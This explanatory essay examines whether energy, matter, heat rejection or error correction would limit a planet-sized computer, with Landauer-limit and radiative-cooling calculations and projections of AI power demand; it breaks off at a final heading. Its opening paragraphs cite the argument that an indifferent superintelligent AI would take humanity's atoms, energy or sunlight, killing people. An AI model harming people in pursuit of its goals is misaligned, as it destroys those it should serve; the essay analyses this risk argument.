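# What would limit a planet-sized computer: energy, matter, heat or errors?

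## What does it mean for one resource to limit a planet-sized computer?

A planet-sized computer, usually nicknamed a "Jupiter brain", is a hypothetical machine that uses a planet's worth of material as computing hardware. Anders Sandberg, who has written about such machines since the 1990s, traces the name in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* to the Extropians mailing list early in that decade. He warns that the name is misleading because the machine may be far smaller than Jupiter and may not resemble a brain. Most proposals use it to run software minds, though it could equally run simulations. Like any computer, it would need power, material, a way to shed heat and a way to correct errors. Physics sets minimum requirements for some of these and engineering sets the rest, so one can estimate how much computing a planet would support and which of the four would limit the machine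 first.

Which resource runs short matters to an argument about AI risk, because each shortage would endanger people in a different way. An AI with almost any open-ended goal could use more computing, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in an often-quoted line that the AI does not hate you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares quotes the line in *But why would the AI kill us?* to support the view that an AI wholly indifferent to humanity would destroy it. For computing, the argument in that line holds only if atoms are scarce. A machine that already holds more matter than it can power or cool gains nothing from the few tens of kilograms in a human body. People might still die because the machine needed something else. Soares also mentions the energy stored in living things, and Yudkowsky's later essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*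 focuses on sunlight. In The Spectator's retelling of a scenario from the book the two published in 2025, the oceans boil on a planet too hot for anything but machines.

### Binding constraints, stocks and flows

Suppose a factory makes steel shelves, each of which takes 10 kilograms of steel and 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Every day the factory receives 1,000 kilograms of steel, enough for 100 shelves, and 300 kilowatt-hours, enough for only 60, so it makes 60. Another 5 kilowatt-hours would raise output to 61, but another tonne of steel would not change it. Electricity is therefore the binding constraint, meaning the resource that would increase output if the factory had more of it, when more of the others would not. If the factory received 500 kilowatt-hours a day, steel and electricity would run out together, and beyond that point steel would be the binding constraint.

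The same arithmetic works for a computer. If each operation takes *e* joules, and each operation per second takes *m* kilograms of hardware, then a machine with *P* watts and *M* kilograms performs at most *P/e* or *M/m* operations per second, whichever is smaller. When *P/e* is smaller, power is the limit, and adding mass does not raise it.

Kilograms and watts measure different kinds of quantity, though. A stock is an amount held, such as the mass of a planet or the energy in its nuclear fuel. A flow is an amount per second, such as sunlight. Dividing a stock of energy by a flow of energy gives a time. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), for example, the physicist Freeman Dyson calculated that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun radiates in 800 years. A computer can also reuse the same atoms for as long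 as its hardware lasts, but energy that has become heat at the machine's own temperature can do no more work.

Which kind of shortage matters depends on the computer's purpose. Flows matter if the goal is to perform as many operations per second as possible, while stocks matter more if the goal is to perform as many as possible before supplies run out. In the second case, the computer may not need to run fast.

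### Why erasing a bit makes heat

A bit is a physical object with two distinguishable states, labelled 0 and 1, such as a capacitor that is either charged or uncharged. A logic operation changes bits according to a rule. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. With these two operations and one that copies a bit, a machine can carry out any digital computation. ERASE sets a bit to 0 regardless of its previous value.

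Anyone can work out the input of NOT from its output. But an output of 0 from AND could have come from three different pairs of inputs, and after ERASE the bit no longer shows what it used to hold. Because of entropy, this difference determines how much energy each operation requires.

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in. A system with *W* equally likely arrangements has entropy *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two arrangements, so its entropy is *k* ln 2. Heat is energy that passes between systems as disordered motion or radiation, and it carries entropy. Heat *Q* that flows into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q/T*, so cold surroundings absorb more entropy per joule than hot ones.

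Now erase a bit that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. Two possible states merge into one. But the microscopic laws of physics are one-to-one, which means that two different states of an isolated system never evolve into the same state. The bit together with its surroundings must therefore still end up differently depending on whether the bit began as 0 or as 1. If the difference now sits in some other bit that the computer can read, then, as Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, points out, the machine has only moved the information. If it has truly erased the bit, the difference has gone into motions that nobody tracks, such as the jostling of molecules, and their entropy has risen by at least *k* ln 2. Pushing that much entropy into surroundings at temperature *T* takes heat of at least

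*kT* ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K (about room temperature).

This is the Landauer limit, named after Rolf Landauer, the IBM physicist who derived it in 1961. One watt at 300 K can power at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per second. At 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, it could power a hundred times as many.

The limit applies to erasing information, not to every operation. Lloyd notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wrongly guessed in the 1950s that it applied to every operation. A NOT operation has no minimum energy requirement, but an AND operation does if the machine discards the inputs. Two random bits go in, the output carries only 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and the missing 1.19 bits must leave as heat. Ordinary computers discard information like this all the time, which is called irreversible computing. Reversible computing keeps enough information to undo every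 step, so no step has to erase anything. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), the astronomer Jason Wright assigns *k* ln 2 of entropy to each binary logical operation, which is reasonable for irreversible computers but doesn't apply to all computers. Wright also finds that an ideal computer that radiates its heat away needs only three quarters of *kT* ln 2 per operation, because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy per joule than the simple ratio *Q/T* gives, though this difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

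The minimum heat also differs from one erasure to another. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, give the modern form of the bound. The heat that flows into each reservoir around the computer is divided by that reservoir's temperature, and the sum of the results must be at least as large as the drop in the computer's entropy. Resetting a bit already known to be 0 doesn't lower the entropy, so it has no minimum heat. For a bit that holds 1 only one time in a hundred, the minimum is about 8% of the full limit.

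The same authors call Landauer's bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers", because real machines work under constraints that keep them from reaching it. A computer has to finish in finite time, and hurrying produces extra entropy. Its clock makes it repeat the same physical cycle, which produces more. Separate circuits also erase bits independently, even when the bits are related. Two bits that always match hold only one bit of uncertainty between them, but erasing them independently generates heat for two. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, come within a factor of ten of the bound, while artificial computers are still several orders of magnitude above it. For a planetary computer, the bound therefore sets the maximum amount of irreversible computing per watt but does not predict how much the computer would achieve.

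The computer's heat must eventually leave as radiation into space. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a black surface of area *A* at temperature *T* radiates σ*AT*⁴ watts, where σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. At 300 K, this is about 460 watts per square metre.

The two laws together show that a machine need not behave like the shelf factory, with its fixed recipe. Wright gives an example in *Dyson Spheres* (2020). A Dyson sphere is a structure, or a swarm of structures, that surrounds a star and captures its light. A larger sphere around the same star spreads the same heat over more area, so its surface runs cooler and each erasure takes less energy. If the sphere uses nearly all the starlight for computing, the erasure rate grows as the three-quarters power of the starlight and the one-quarter power of the area. Doubling the starlight increases computation by 68%, and doubling the area increases it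 by 19%. Neither resource is the limit in the strict sense, because more of either one helps. But sixteen times the area only doubles the output, which Wright describes as "strongly diminishing returns". The practical question is therefore which resource would add the most computation if increased slightly.

### Four ways to run short

Power is the first limit if hardware sits idle for lack of energy. This is likely for a computer that has a whole planet's matter to build with but only the sunlight falling on that planet for power.

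Matter runs short first in the opposite case, when energy goes to waste because there is too little hardware to capture or use it. In 1960, Dyson suggested that a civilisation might leave part of its star's light unused for lack of accessible matter. If every processor needs a little of some rare element, that element can run out while most of the planet is still rock.

Heat rejection is closely tied to power, since in steady operation every watt that enters a computer leaves as heat. Heat rejection is the tighter limit when the machine carries its own energy source, such as fusion fuel, and could generate more power than its surface can radiate at a temperature the hardware survives. The problem grows with size because a solid computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Doubling the radius produces eight times the heat, with four times the area to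 radiate it.

Unlike the other resources, error correction can't be stockpiled. Sandberg lists thermal noise, quantum tunnelling and cosmic rays as causes of hardware errors, and says they grow more serious as components shrink. Finding and repairing errors takes spare components, extra operations and energy, so errors increase the amount of every other resource that a computation needs. Errors become the limit themselves if each added kilogram of hardware needs so much checking and repair that it contributes no useful work. A large machine that computes slowly seems the most vulnerable, since its parts can develop errors while idle.

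This list leaves out the speed of light, which also constrains a large computer but is secondary when the measure is total computation, as it is here. By Sandberg's figures, a signal needs 0.04 seconds to cross a sphere 6,000 kilometres in radius, so the whole machine could act in step only about 25 times a second. The delay restricts which problems the machine can tackle as a single unit, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations its parts can perform separately.

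### How the question arose

Dyson proposed that astronomers look for the infrared glow of civilisations that had enclosed their stars, and named the supplies of matter and energy as the factors that ultimately limit a technically advanced species. Dyson estimated that Jupiter's mass, spread over a shell at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two to three metres thick. Computing entered the discussion only in the 1990s, with the Jupiter brain. In July 1999 Robert Bradbury declared that idea obsolete in a mailing-list post, *M-Brains trump J-Brains*. Bradbury argued that a solid object the size of Jupiter would melt if it used a star's whole output, and that most of its energy would go to pumping coolant. Bradbury proposed instead a "Matrioshka brain", a nest of computing shells around a star in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the hotter one inside it. That December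 the *Journal of Transhumanism* published Sandberg's *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999), which reviewed the physical limits on density, speed, size, energy dissipation and communication, and illustrated them with designs. In a 2000 paper, Lloyd set engineering aside to work out what the constants of nature allow, using a one-kilogram computer as the example, and concluded that energy limits speed and entropy limits memory. Wright's papers are part of a more recent effort to work out the exact thermodynamics of star-sized machines.

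These authors did not all analyze the same machine, which explains some of their disagreement. Bradbury's design had to handle a star's entire energy output, so heat and layout became major concerns. Lloyd assumed complete control over every particle, which removes most practical shortages. Comparing their results requires a common set of quantities.

### Reference values

| Quantity | Value | For comparison |
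|---|---|---|
| Mass of Earth | 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg | 18 times the mass of Mercury |
| Mass of Mercury | 3.30 × 10²³ kg | 5.5% of the mass of Earth |
| Surface area of Earth | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² | four times the disc that Earth presents to the Sun |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | about 8,500 times human energy use |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 2.2 billion times the sunlight reaching Earth |
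| Human energy use | about 2 × 10¹³ W | an average of roughly 2.4 kW per person |

The figure for sunlight is the amount that arrives at the top of the atmosphere, before clouds and ice reflect some of it.

The powers in this table span a far wider range than the masses. Earth's mass divided by the sunlight that reaches Earth is 35,000 tonnes per watt. Divided by the Sun's whole output, it is 16 grams per watt, and Mercury's mass would provide less than one gram per watt. A shortage of atoms is therefore hard to imagine for a computer that runs on Earth's sunlight, but plausible for one that captures a star's whole output.

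## How much power could a planetary computer draw?

Besides Earth's sunlight, a computer built from the planet's matter could use the planet's fuels, some of which exist in enormous quantities, and sunlight captured by collectors in space. The table compares the main sources with the needs of a computer running on 10¹⁷ watts, a little over half of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

| Source | Amount | For a 10¹⁷-watt computer |
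|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 1.7 times what it needs |
| Heat flowing out of Earth's interior | 4.7 × 10¹³ W | 0.05% of what it needs |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 3.8 billion times what it needs |
| Fossil fuel (proved reserves) | 4 × 10²² J | lasts 5 days |
| Uranium and thorium in the crust and mantle | 3 × 10³¹ J | lasts 10 million years |
| Deuterium in the oceans | 1.6 × 10³¹ J | lasts 5 million years |
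| Ordinary hydrogen in the oceans | 10³⁵ J | lasts 30 billion years |

The stocks are rounded estimates of the heat each fuel could release, before losses in turning it into electricity. Proved reserves are the coal, oil and gas that companies can extract profitably from known deposits. Including poorer deposits might multiply the total by ten or more, so the fuel would last a couple of months instead of five days.

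A kilogram of uranium or thorium releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules if every atom splits, three million times as much as a kilogram of coal. The crust and mantle hold roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ kilograms of the two metals, but they make up only about one part in ten million of the rock. An average kilogram of rock therefore contains about 8 million joules of nuclear energy, a third as much as a kilogram of coal, and it is an open question whether a machine could extract the fuel using less energy than the fuel would release. Geologists have identified about 8 million tonnes of uranium in deposits, which would run the computer for less than three months if reactors split every atom. Most of today's reactors split less than 1% of the mined uranium.

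Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, makes up about one in 6,400 of the hydrogen atoms in seawater. It is among the easier fuels for fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei. Ordinary hydrogen is the largest fuel stock on the list, but it may be unusable because nobody knows how to use it as reactor fuel. Its fusion begins when two protons meet and one turns into a neutron, which happens so rarely that a typical proton in the Sun's core goes billions of years before fusing.

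A computer that could use Earth's uranium, thorium and deuterium would not be limited to the power of the sunlight reaching the planet. It could run at a hundred times that power for almost 90,000 years, although the planet would have to radiate all of it as heat. But all of Earth's uranium and thorium would match the Sun's total output for only about a day, the deuterium for half a day and the ordinary hydrogen for eight years. Collectors built around the Sun would therefore provide more power over a long period than burning the planet's fuel.

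### What AI uses today

The world's total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That was 1.7% more than in 2024, and fossil fuels supplied 86% of it. The 2025 total is equivalent to an average power of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts.

Data centres account for a very small part of this. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets, puts their electricity use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours. Averaged over the year, that is 55 gigawatts, or 55 billion watts. It is about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity the world used that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

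AI's share of data-centre electricity use depends on what is included. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that servers designed for AI used 95 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use 175 in 2026, or 31% of the data-centre total. The 2026 figure excludes cooling and is equivalent to an average of 20 gigawatts. The power of the sunlight reaching Earth is almost nine million times as much.

AI's electricity use is growing fast. Gartner's figures imply an 84% rise in AI servers' electricity use in 2026. The IEA reports that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while data centres as a whole used 17% more. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours for all data centres by the end of the decade. Gartner now expects more than 1,200, according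 to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*.

The companies building these data centres already describe power as scarce. The same article quotes Linglan Wang of Gartner as saying that AI capacity is "now constrained by power availability". The companies mostly lack equipment and grid connections. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* gives waiting times of about five years for gas turbines, two to three for transformers and one to two for high-end memory. Some developers plan to generate electricity on site to avoid the queue for the grid, but only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts proposed is under construction. Chips are also scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, to last at least until the end of 2027. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, calls power grids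 the real bottleneck, but which shortage comes first probably varies from site to site, depending on whether a company is still waiting for chips or for a grid connection.

In these shortages, the fuel and sunlight exist, but a data centre lacks the turbine, cable or permit it needs to get that energy on time. More turbines and cables would not help if the energy itself ran out, but data centres use about one three-millionth of the power in the sunlight reaching Earth, so they are far from that point. Manufacturers can relieve a shortage of turbines by building factories, which takes years. A planet-sized computer would take far longer to build, so today's queues are poor evidence about what would limit it.

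### From watts to computation

At the Landauer limit, the number of bits a computer can erase per second is its power divided by *kT* ln 2. For the sunlight reaching Earth and a computer at 300 K,

1.7 × 10¹⁷ W ÷ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 6 × 10³⁷ erasures per second.

This assumes that the computer turns all the sunlight into useful work, which thermodynamics forbids. Sunlight carries entropy, and the machine has to get rid of it. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, give the largest usable fraction as

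1 − (4/3)(*T*₀/*T*) + (1/3)(*T*₀/*T*)⁴,

where *T* is the temperature of the star's surface and *T*₀ that of the machine. For the Sun, at about 5,800 K, and a machine at 300 K, the fraction is 93%. The formula treats sunlight as arriving from every direction, which real collectors could approach only by concentrating it with mirrors or lenses. The correction is small compared with the losses in actual devices. Plants turn only 3 to 6% of the sunlight they receive into chemical energy.

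The same calculation for the Sun's total power output gives about 10⁴⁷ erasures per second, which is also Scharf and Witkowski's result for a Dyson sphere at 290 K.

Real chips are very far from this limit. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and performs at most about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ additions and multiplications per second on 16-bit numbers. Each of these operations therefore takes 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If such chips used all the sunlight reaching Earth, they would perform

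1.7 × 10¹⁷ W ÷ 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ J ≈ 4 × 10²⁹ operations per second.

That is 150 million times smaller than the number of erasures, but the two figures count different things, because multiplying two numbers takes many steps on single bits. Scharf and Witkowski suppose that an operation on 32-bit numbers takes roughly 32², or about a thousand, bit operations. The same rule gives 256 for 16-bit numbers, so the chip uses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit operation, some 600,000 times the Landauer limit. The rule is crude and could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Scharf and Witkowski estimate that an average digital system uses millions of times the limit.

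The figure for the chip also overstates its performance in practice. Chips seldom reach their rated speed, and about a third of the electricity in Gartner's estimate for 2026 goes to cooling and other infrastructure. Newer chips do better, but not by enough to matter on this scale.

Better hardware could therefore matter almost as much as more power. Moving from today's 20 gigawatts to all the sunlight on Earth would multiply AI's computation by nearly nine million at the same efficiency. Reaching the Landauer limit would multiply it by another 600,000, though real computers may never get there because of the constraints that Wolpert and colleagues describe. But even a tenfold cut in energy per operation would increase the output of a computer short of power as much as ten times the sunlight would.

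### Computational zones

A star's habitable zone is the region where a planet could have liquid water. Scharf and Witkowski generalize this to a "computational zone", any environment where computation can take place. They treat life as a form of computation, so the idea covers cells as well as machines. They compare environments by three properties.

- **Capacity** is the number of physical states available to hold information, together with the fastest rate at which they can change.
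- **Energy** is the power available to do useful work, divided by the energy that each operation needs.
- **Instantiation, or substrate,** is the material that does the computing and the conditions in which it works. Silicon melts at about 1,410 °C, for example, while a mechanical computer made of tungsten could operate up to 3,422 °C.

Scharf and Witkowski calculate how far from its star a planet's surface could support the most operations per square metre if energy were the only limit. Moving closer to the star raises the temperature, and with it the energy needed for each erasure, but the light grows stronger much faster. The best distance is only 1.25 times the star's radius, measured from the star's centre. Around a star like the Sun, the planet's surface would then be at about 3,670 K, far above silicon's melting point and only about 25 degrees below tungsten's. When Scharf and Witkowski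 also assume that operations work best at the temperatures Earth's organisms prefer, the best region moves out to roughly the ordinary habitable zone.

Scharf and Witkowski's estimate for life on Earth is closer to the problem of a planetary computer. Earth's organisms contain about 5 × 10³⁷ DNA bases, the chemical letters of the genetic code. If cells transcribed all of them at once, at 10 to 40 bases per second, they would perform up to 10³⁹ operations per second. At roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation, this would take 10²⁰ watts, a thousand times the sunlight that Earth's surface absorbs. Scharf and Witkowski conclude that the true rate is below 10³⁰ to 10³² operations per second, so almost all DNA is idle at any moment. Life on Earth thus has far more DNA than it has the energy to transcribe at once. This doesn't prove that energy is the limit, since a cell doesn't need most of its genes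 most of the time.

In this framework, a brown dwarf could also be a power source. Brown dwarfs are too light to sustain hydrogen fusion as stars do, but they still glow. Scharf and Witkowski give their output as 10²¹ to 10²³ watts, which is thousands to hundreds of thousands of times the sunlight reaching Earth. Because a brown dwarf is so dim, a shell around it could be a tenth as wide as Earth's orbit and need only 1% of the material of a shell as wide as the orbit.

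The three properties don't combine into a single score. In their Dyson-sphere example, Scharf and Witkowski calculate only the energy limit and leave out the supply of hardware, so their result is an upper bound.

### When would AI's demand equal the sunlight reaching Earth?

Suppose AI servers use 20 gigawatts in 2026 and their power use grows by 50% a year, the rate the IEA reported for AI-focused data centres in 2025. Their power use would then double every 1.7 years. The sunlight reaching Earth carries 8.7 million times as much power as those 20 gigawatts. That is 23 doublings, so demand would match it after 39 years, around 2065. The Sun's total output is another 31 doublings away, and demand would match that around 2118.

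The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If the true figure for 2026 were 40 gigawatts, the date would move forward by only one doubling time.

| Growth in AI's power use | Doubling time | Demand equals sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 84% a year (Gartner's estimate for 2026) | 1.1 years | about 2052 |
| 50% a year (IEA, for 2025) | 1.7 years | about 2065 |
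| Tripling in five years (IEA projection for 2025 to 2030) | 3.2 years | about 2099 |

All three rates come from figures published in 2026, but the dates span almost half a century. Gartner expects growth to fall from 84% in 2026 to 48% in 2027.

Forecasters have had trouble with much shorter periods. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF raised its projection for the power demand of US data centres in 2035 from 106 to 194 gigawatts in seven months. The new figure is about two and a half times the one it had published 15 months earlier. Forecasts can also be too high. Gartner (2024) predicted that AI servers would need 500 terawatt-hours a year by 2027, but its latest forecast for that year is 258. The two forecasts may not count the same servers, because the older one implies about 190 terawatt-hours in 2023, twice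 Gartner's current figure for 2025.

Changing efficiency makes the trend even harder to project. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but newer uses such as AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. Total demand is the product of these numbers, so a small change in any of them, compounded over decades, moves the projected date a long way.

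The world's energy supply would limit AI's growth long before sunlight did. At 50% a year, AI would need as much power as humanity now uses by about 2043. Until then it could grow by taking a larger share of the world's energy, but afterwards it could grow only as fast as the total supply. That supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, and at this rate it would take about 540 years to equal the sunlight reaching Earth. To get there by 2065, it would have to double every 1.7 years instead of every 41. People have never expanded it nearly that fast, so the early dates assume that machines could build power plants or solar collectors, and the factories to make them, far faster than people do.

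## How fast can a planet-sized computer get rid of its heat?

An Earth-sized body with no atmosphere that absorbed all the sunlight reaching Earth would settle at 278 K (5 °C), where its surface radiates the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts it absorbs. A planetary computer that ran only on this sunlight would therefore have no trouble with heat, as long as it could move the heat to its surface. Heat becomes a problem when the machine adds power from fuel or from collectors in space. At 400 K, roughly as hot as ordinary silicon chips can run, the same surface radiates 7.4 × 10¹⁷ watts, a little over four times the power of the sunlight. To radiate a hundred times the power of the sunlight, which Earth's nuclear fuels could supply for a long time, the surface would have to be at 880 K (about 610 °C).

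### Why large computers are hard to cool

Because heat grows with volume and cooling only with surface area, a solid computer has a largest possible size. If each cubic metre produces *P* watts, a ball of radius *R* produces (4/3)π*R*³*P* watts, and its surface at temperature *T* radiates 4π*R*²σ*T*⁴ watts. Setting the two equal gives the radius of the largest ball that radiation alone can cool:

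*R* = 3σ*T*⁴/*P*.

In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg uses this formula with a temperature of 3,600 K, above which he expects any molecular material to melt. A computer chip produces up to about 100 watts per cubic centimetre, so a solid ball of chips could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. A human brain produces about 0.0143 watts per cubic centimetre, so a ball of brain tissue could have a radius of up to 2 kilometres.

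Both balls would be twice as hot as molten steel. At 300 K, the maximum radius shrinks to 0.014 millimetres for the chips and 10 centimetres for brain tissue, not much larger than a real brain. An Earth-sized ball at 300 K could produce only 0.0002 watts of heat per cubic metre. If it produced heat as densely as a chip does, its total output would be 10²⁹ watts, nearly 300 times that of the Sun.

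More efficient components would allow a larger ball, but they can also be packed more tightly. A reader's comment on the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) cites a 2003 calculation by Zhirnov and colleagues for switches that use the least energy physics allows. Packed as densely as possible, they would give off 5 to 10 million watts per square centimetre, about a thousand times as much as the same area of the Sun's surface.

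Under Sandberg's formula, hardware that tolerates more heat allows a much larger computer. If the hardware could run 10% hotter, the largest ball would be 46% wider and hold three times as much hardware. Total computation grows as the twelfth power of the temperature, assuming that each operation takes the same energy in hotter hardware. That assumption fails near the Landauer limit, where the energy per erasure rises with temperature.

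The formula also assumes that heat reaches the surface easily, and in a large solid it doesn't. For heat to flow outward by conduction, the centre must be hotter than the surface by *PR*²/6κ, where κ is the material's thermal conductivity. Diamond conducts heat about five times as well as copper, but even in diamond the centre of Sandberg's two-kilometre ball would have to be almost 5 million degrees hotter than its surface. A large computer therefore needs a coolant.

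### Pumping heat to the surface

Sandberg models a ball threaded with coolant pipes. Suppose a ball of radius *R* contains *V* cubic metres of hardware. The hardware produces *PV* watts, all of which must pass through the outermost layer. If each square metre of pipe cross-section carries *X* watts, the pipes occupy *PV/X* square metres of that layer, and new hardware can fill only the rest. Adding one thin layer after another gives

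d*V*/d*R* = 4π*R*² − *PV/X*.

In a small ball, the pipes take up little room. As the ball grows, they crowd out the hardware, and *V* approaches 4π*R*²*X/P*. The hardware then produces *X* watts for each square metre of the ball's surface, however large the ball is. Pumping raises the heat that each square metre of surface has to handle, but total heat still grows with the area, not the volume.

Sandberg's example uses quantum dots, tiny specks of semiconductor that can hold single electrons. At full speed they would produce about 62,000 watts per cubic metre, and he assumes pipes that carry 100,000 watts per square metre. By his formula, a ball one kilometre in radius would hold 20 million cubic metres of hardware, or 0.5% of its volume. (He gives 7.7 million, apparently because he left out a cube in the arithmetic.) The hardware in an Earth-sized ball, spread over its surface, would be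 only 1.6 metres deep. But Sandberg assumes reversible hardware, whose energy use falls faster than its speed, so running at 3% of full speed would cut the heat a thousandfold and let hardware fill 86% of the one-kilometre ball.

The model leaves out the energy needed to pump the coolant. Carrying 10¹⁷ watts in water that warms by 50 °C would take about 480 million tonnes of water per second, over 2,000 times the flow of the Amazon. A reader commenting on Sandberg's article suggests replacing the liquid with solid bodies that pick up heat near the computer and release it far away. Sandberg replies that only the coolant's heat capacity and the mass moved per second matter, so solid coolant has no basic advantage.

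The pipes also deliver heat faster than a cool surface can radiate it. At 300 K, a square metre radiates 460 watts, so a computer whose pipes brought 100,000 watts to each square metre of its surface would need radiators with over 200 times that surface area. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Bioastronomy* (1999), Sandberg wrote that a planet-sized computer would probably need cooling fins in orbit around it. Splitting the machine into many small computers increases the total surface, but Bradbury pointed out that each one's waste heat then warms its neighbours. Shielding them from one another takes material, and the extra cooling takes power.

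Sandberg's best-known design, Zeus, is a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021) gives its diameter as 18,000 kilometres and its mass as 1.8 times Earth's. A shield around the ball blocks radiation and carries the radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply the power. Only the outer 1.35 kilometres of the ball computes and stores data, while the interior carries optical links between distant parts of that layer.

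The same article quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second. If every operation erased one bit, a computer the size of Zeus would need a surface temperature of about 5,500 K to radiate the heat, so it would vaporize. At 300 K, it would need radiators with 6,000 times Zeus's surface area. Zeus avoids this problem because most of its logic is reversible. Sandberg concludes that any real planet-sized system would either compute reversibly or consist mostly of passive storage.

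### Should the computer run hot or cold?

At the Landauer limit, a joule pays for 1/(*kT* ln 2) erasures, so a machine at half the temperature erases twice as many bits with the same energy. But a radiator at half the temperature gives off only a sixteenth as much heat per square metre. Multiplying the two gives the number of erasures per second that each square metre of radiator can support:

σ*T*⁴ ÷ (*kT* ln 2) = σ*T*³/(*k* ln 2).

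| Temperature | Erasures per joule | Radiator area for 10¹⁷ W | Erasures per second per m² of radiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 K | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 4,300 times Earth's surface | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 300 K | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 43% of Earth's surface | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 600 K | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.7% of Earth's surface | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3,600 K | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% of Earth's surface | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |

A computer with plenty of energy but little radiating area should therefore run as hot as its hardware can stand, while one with scarce energy and plenty of area should run as cold as its surroundings allow. When power and area are both fixed, the temperature is fixed too, because the radiators must give off exactly the power that comes in. That temperature falls only as the fourth root of the area, so adding area brings the diminishing returns that Wright described.

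Cold radiators also need shade, because at Earth's distance from the Sun, a surface facing the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre, three times what it would radiate at 300 K. Sandberg proposes a large reflector on the sunward side, so that the radiators face only starlight and the 3 K background of space.

Sandberg's maximum erasure rates for a planet-sized computer are too high by a factor of 2.3. He assumes a power density of 1 to 10 watts per cubic metre, which fits a planet-sized ball at 3,600 K. At that temperature, he gives a maximum of 6.7 × 10¹⁹ to 6.7 × 10²⁰ erasures per second in each cubic metre, but the correct range is 2.9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.9 × 10²⁰. Using the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm would produce exactly this error.

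A more serious problem is that Sandberg applies the same 1 to 10 watts per cubic metre to a machine at 3 K, and so finds that it erases 1,200 times as many bits as one at 3,600 K. By his own radius formula, a ball at 3 K that produces one watt per cubic metre can be at most 0.014 millimetres in radius. An Earth-sized ball at 3 K could produce only 2 × 10⁻¹² watts per cubic metre, enough for 7.5 × 10¹⁰ erasures per second. At 3,600 K, the same ball could perform 1.3 × 10²⁰ per second, so the cold machine is 1.7 billion times slower.

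Separate radiators could in principle make up the difference. To get rid of one watt per cubic metre at 3 K, an Earth-sized machine would need radiators with at least the surface area of a sphere nearly as wide as Neptune's orbit.

### Why refrigeration does not help

A refrigerator would let the processors run cold, where erasing bits takes less energy, while the radiators ran hot and stayed small. But the refrigerator would use energy too. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives the limit for a data centre. If each joule of electricity used for cooling removes *C* joules of heat, at most *C*/(1 + *C*) of the total power is left for computing. For an ideal refrigerator that moves heat from processors at temperature *T*₁ to radiators at *T*₂, this fraction is *T*₁/*T*₂.

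Each erasure at the processors takes *kT*₁ ln 2. Including the refrigerator's share, the total is

*kT*₁ ln 2 × (*T*₂/*T*₁) = *kT*₂ ln 2,

which is what the erasure would have taken if the processors had been as hot as the radiators. With processors at 3 K and radiators at 300 K, for example, each erasure is a hundred times cheaper, but only 1% of the power is left to pay for erasures. The best possible refrigerator breaks even, and every real one loses. The temperature that counts is the radiators'.

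Cooling can still be worthwhile for hardware far above the Landauer limit. Superconducting circuits work only when cold, but they would use less energy overall than ordinary chips if they saved more than their refrigerators used. A heat pump can also reduce the radiator area needed. Pumping heat from processors at 300 K to radiators at 600 K at least doubles the total power, but each square metre of radiator then emits sixteen times as much, so the radiators need as little as an eighth of the area.

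### How hot would Earth get?

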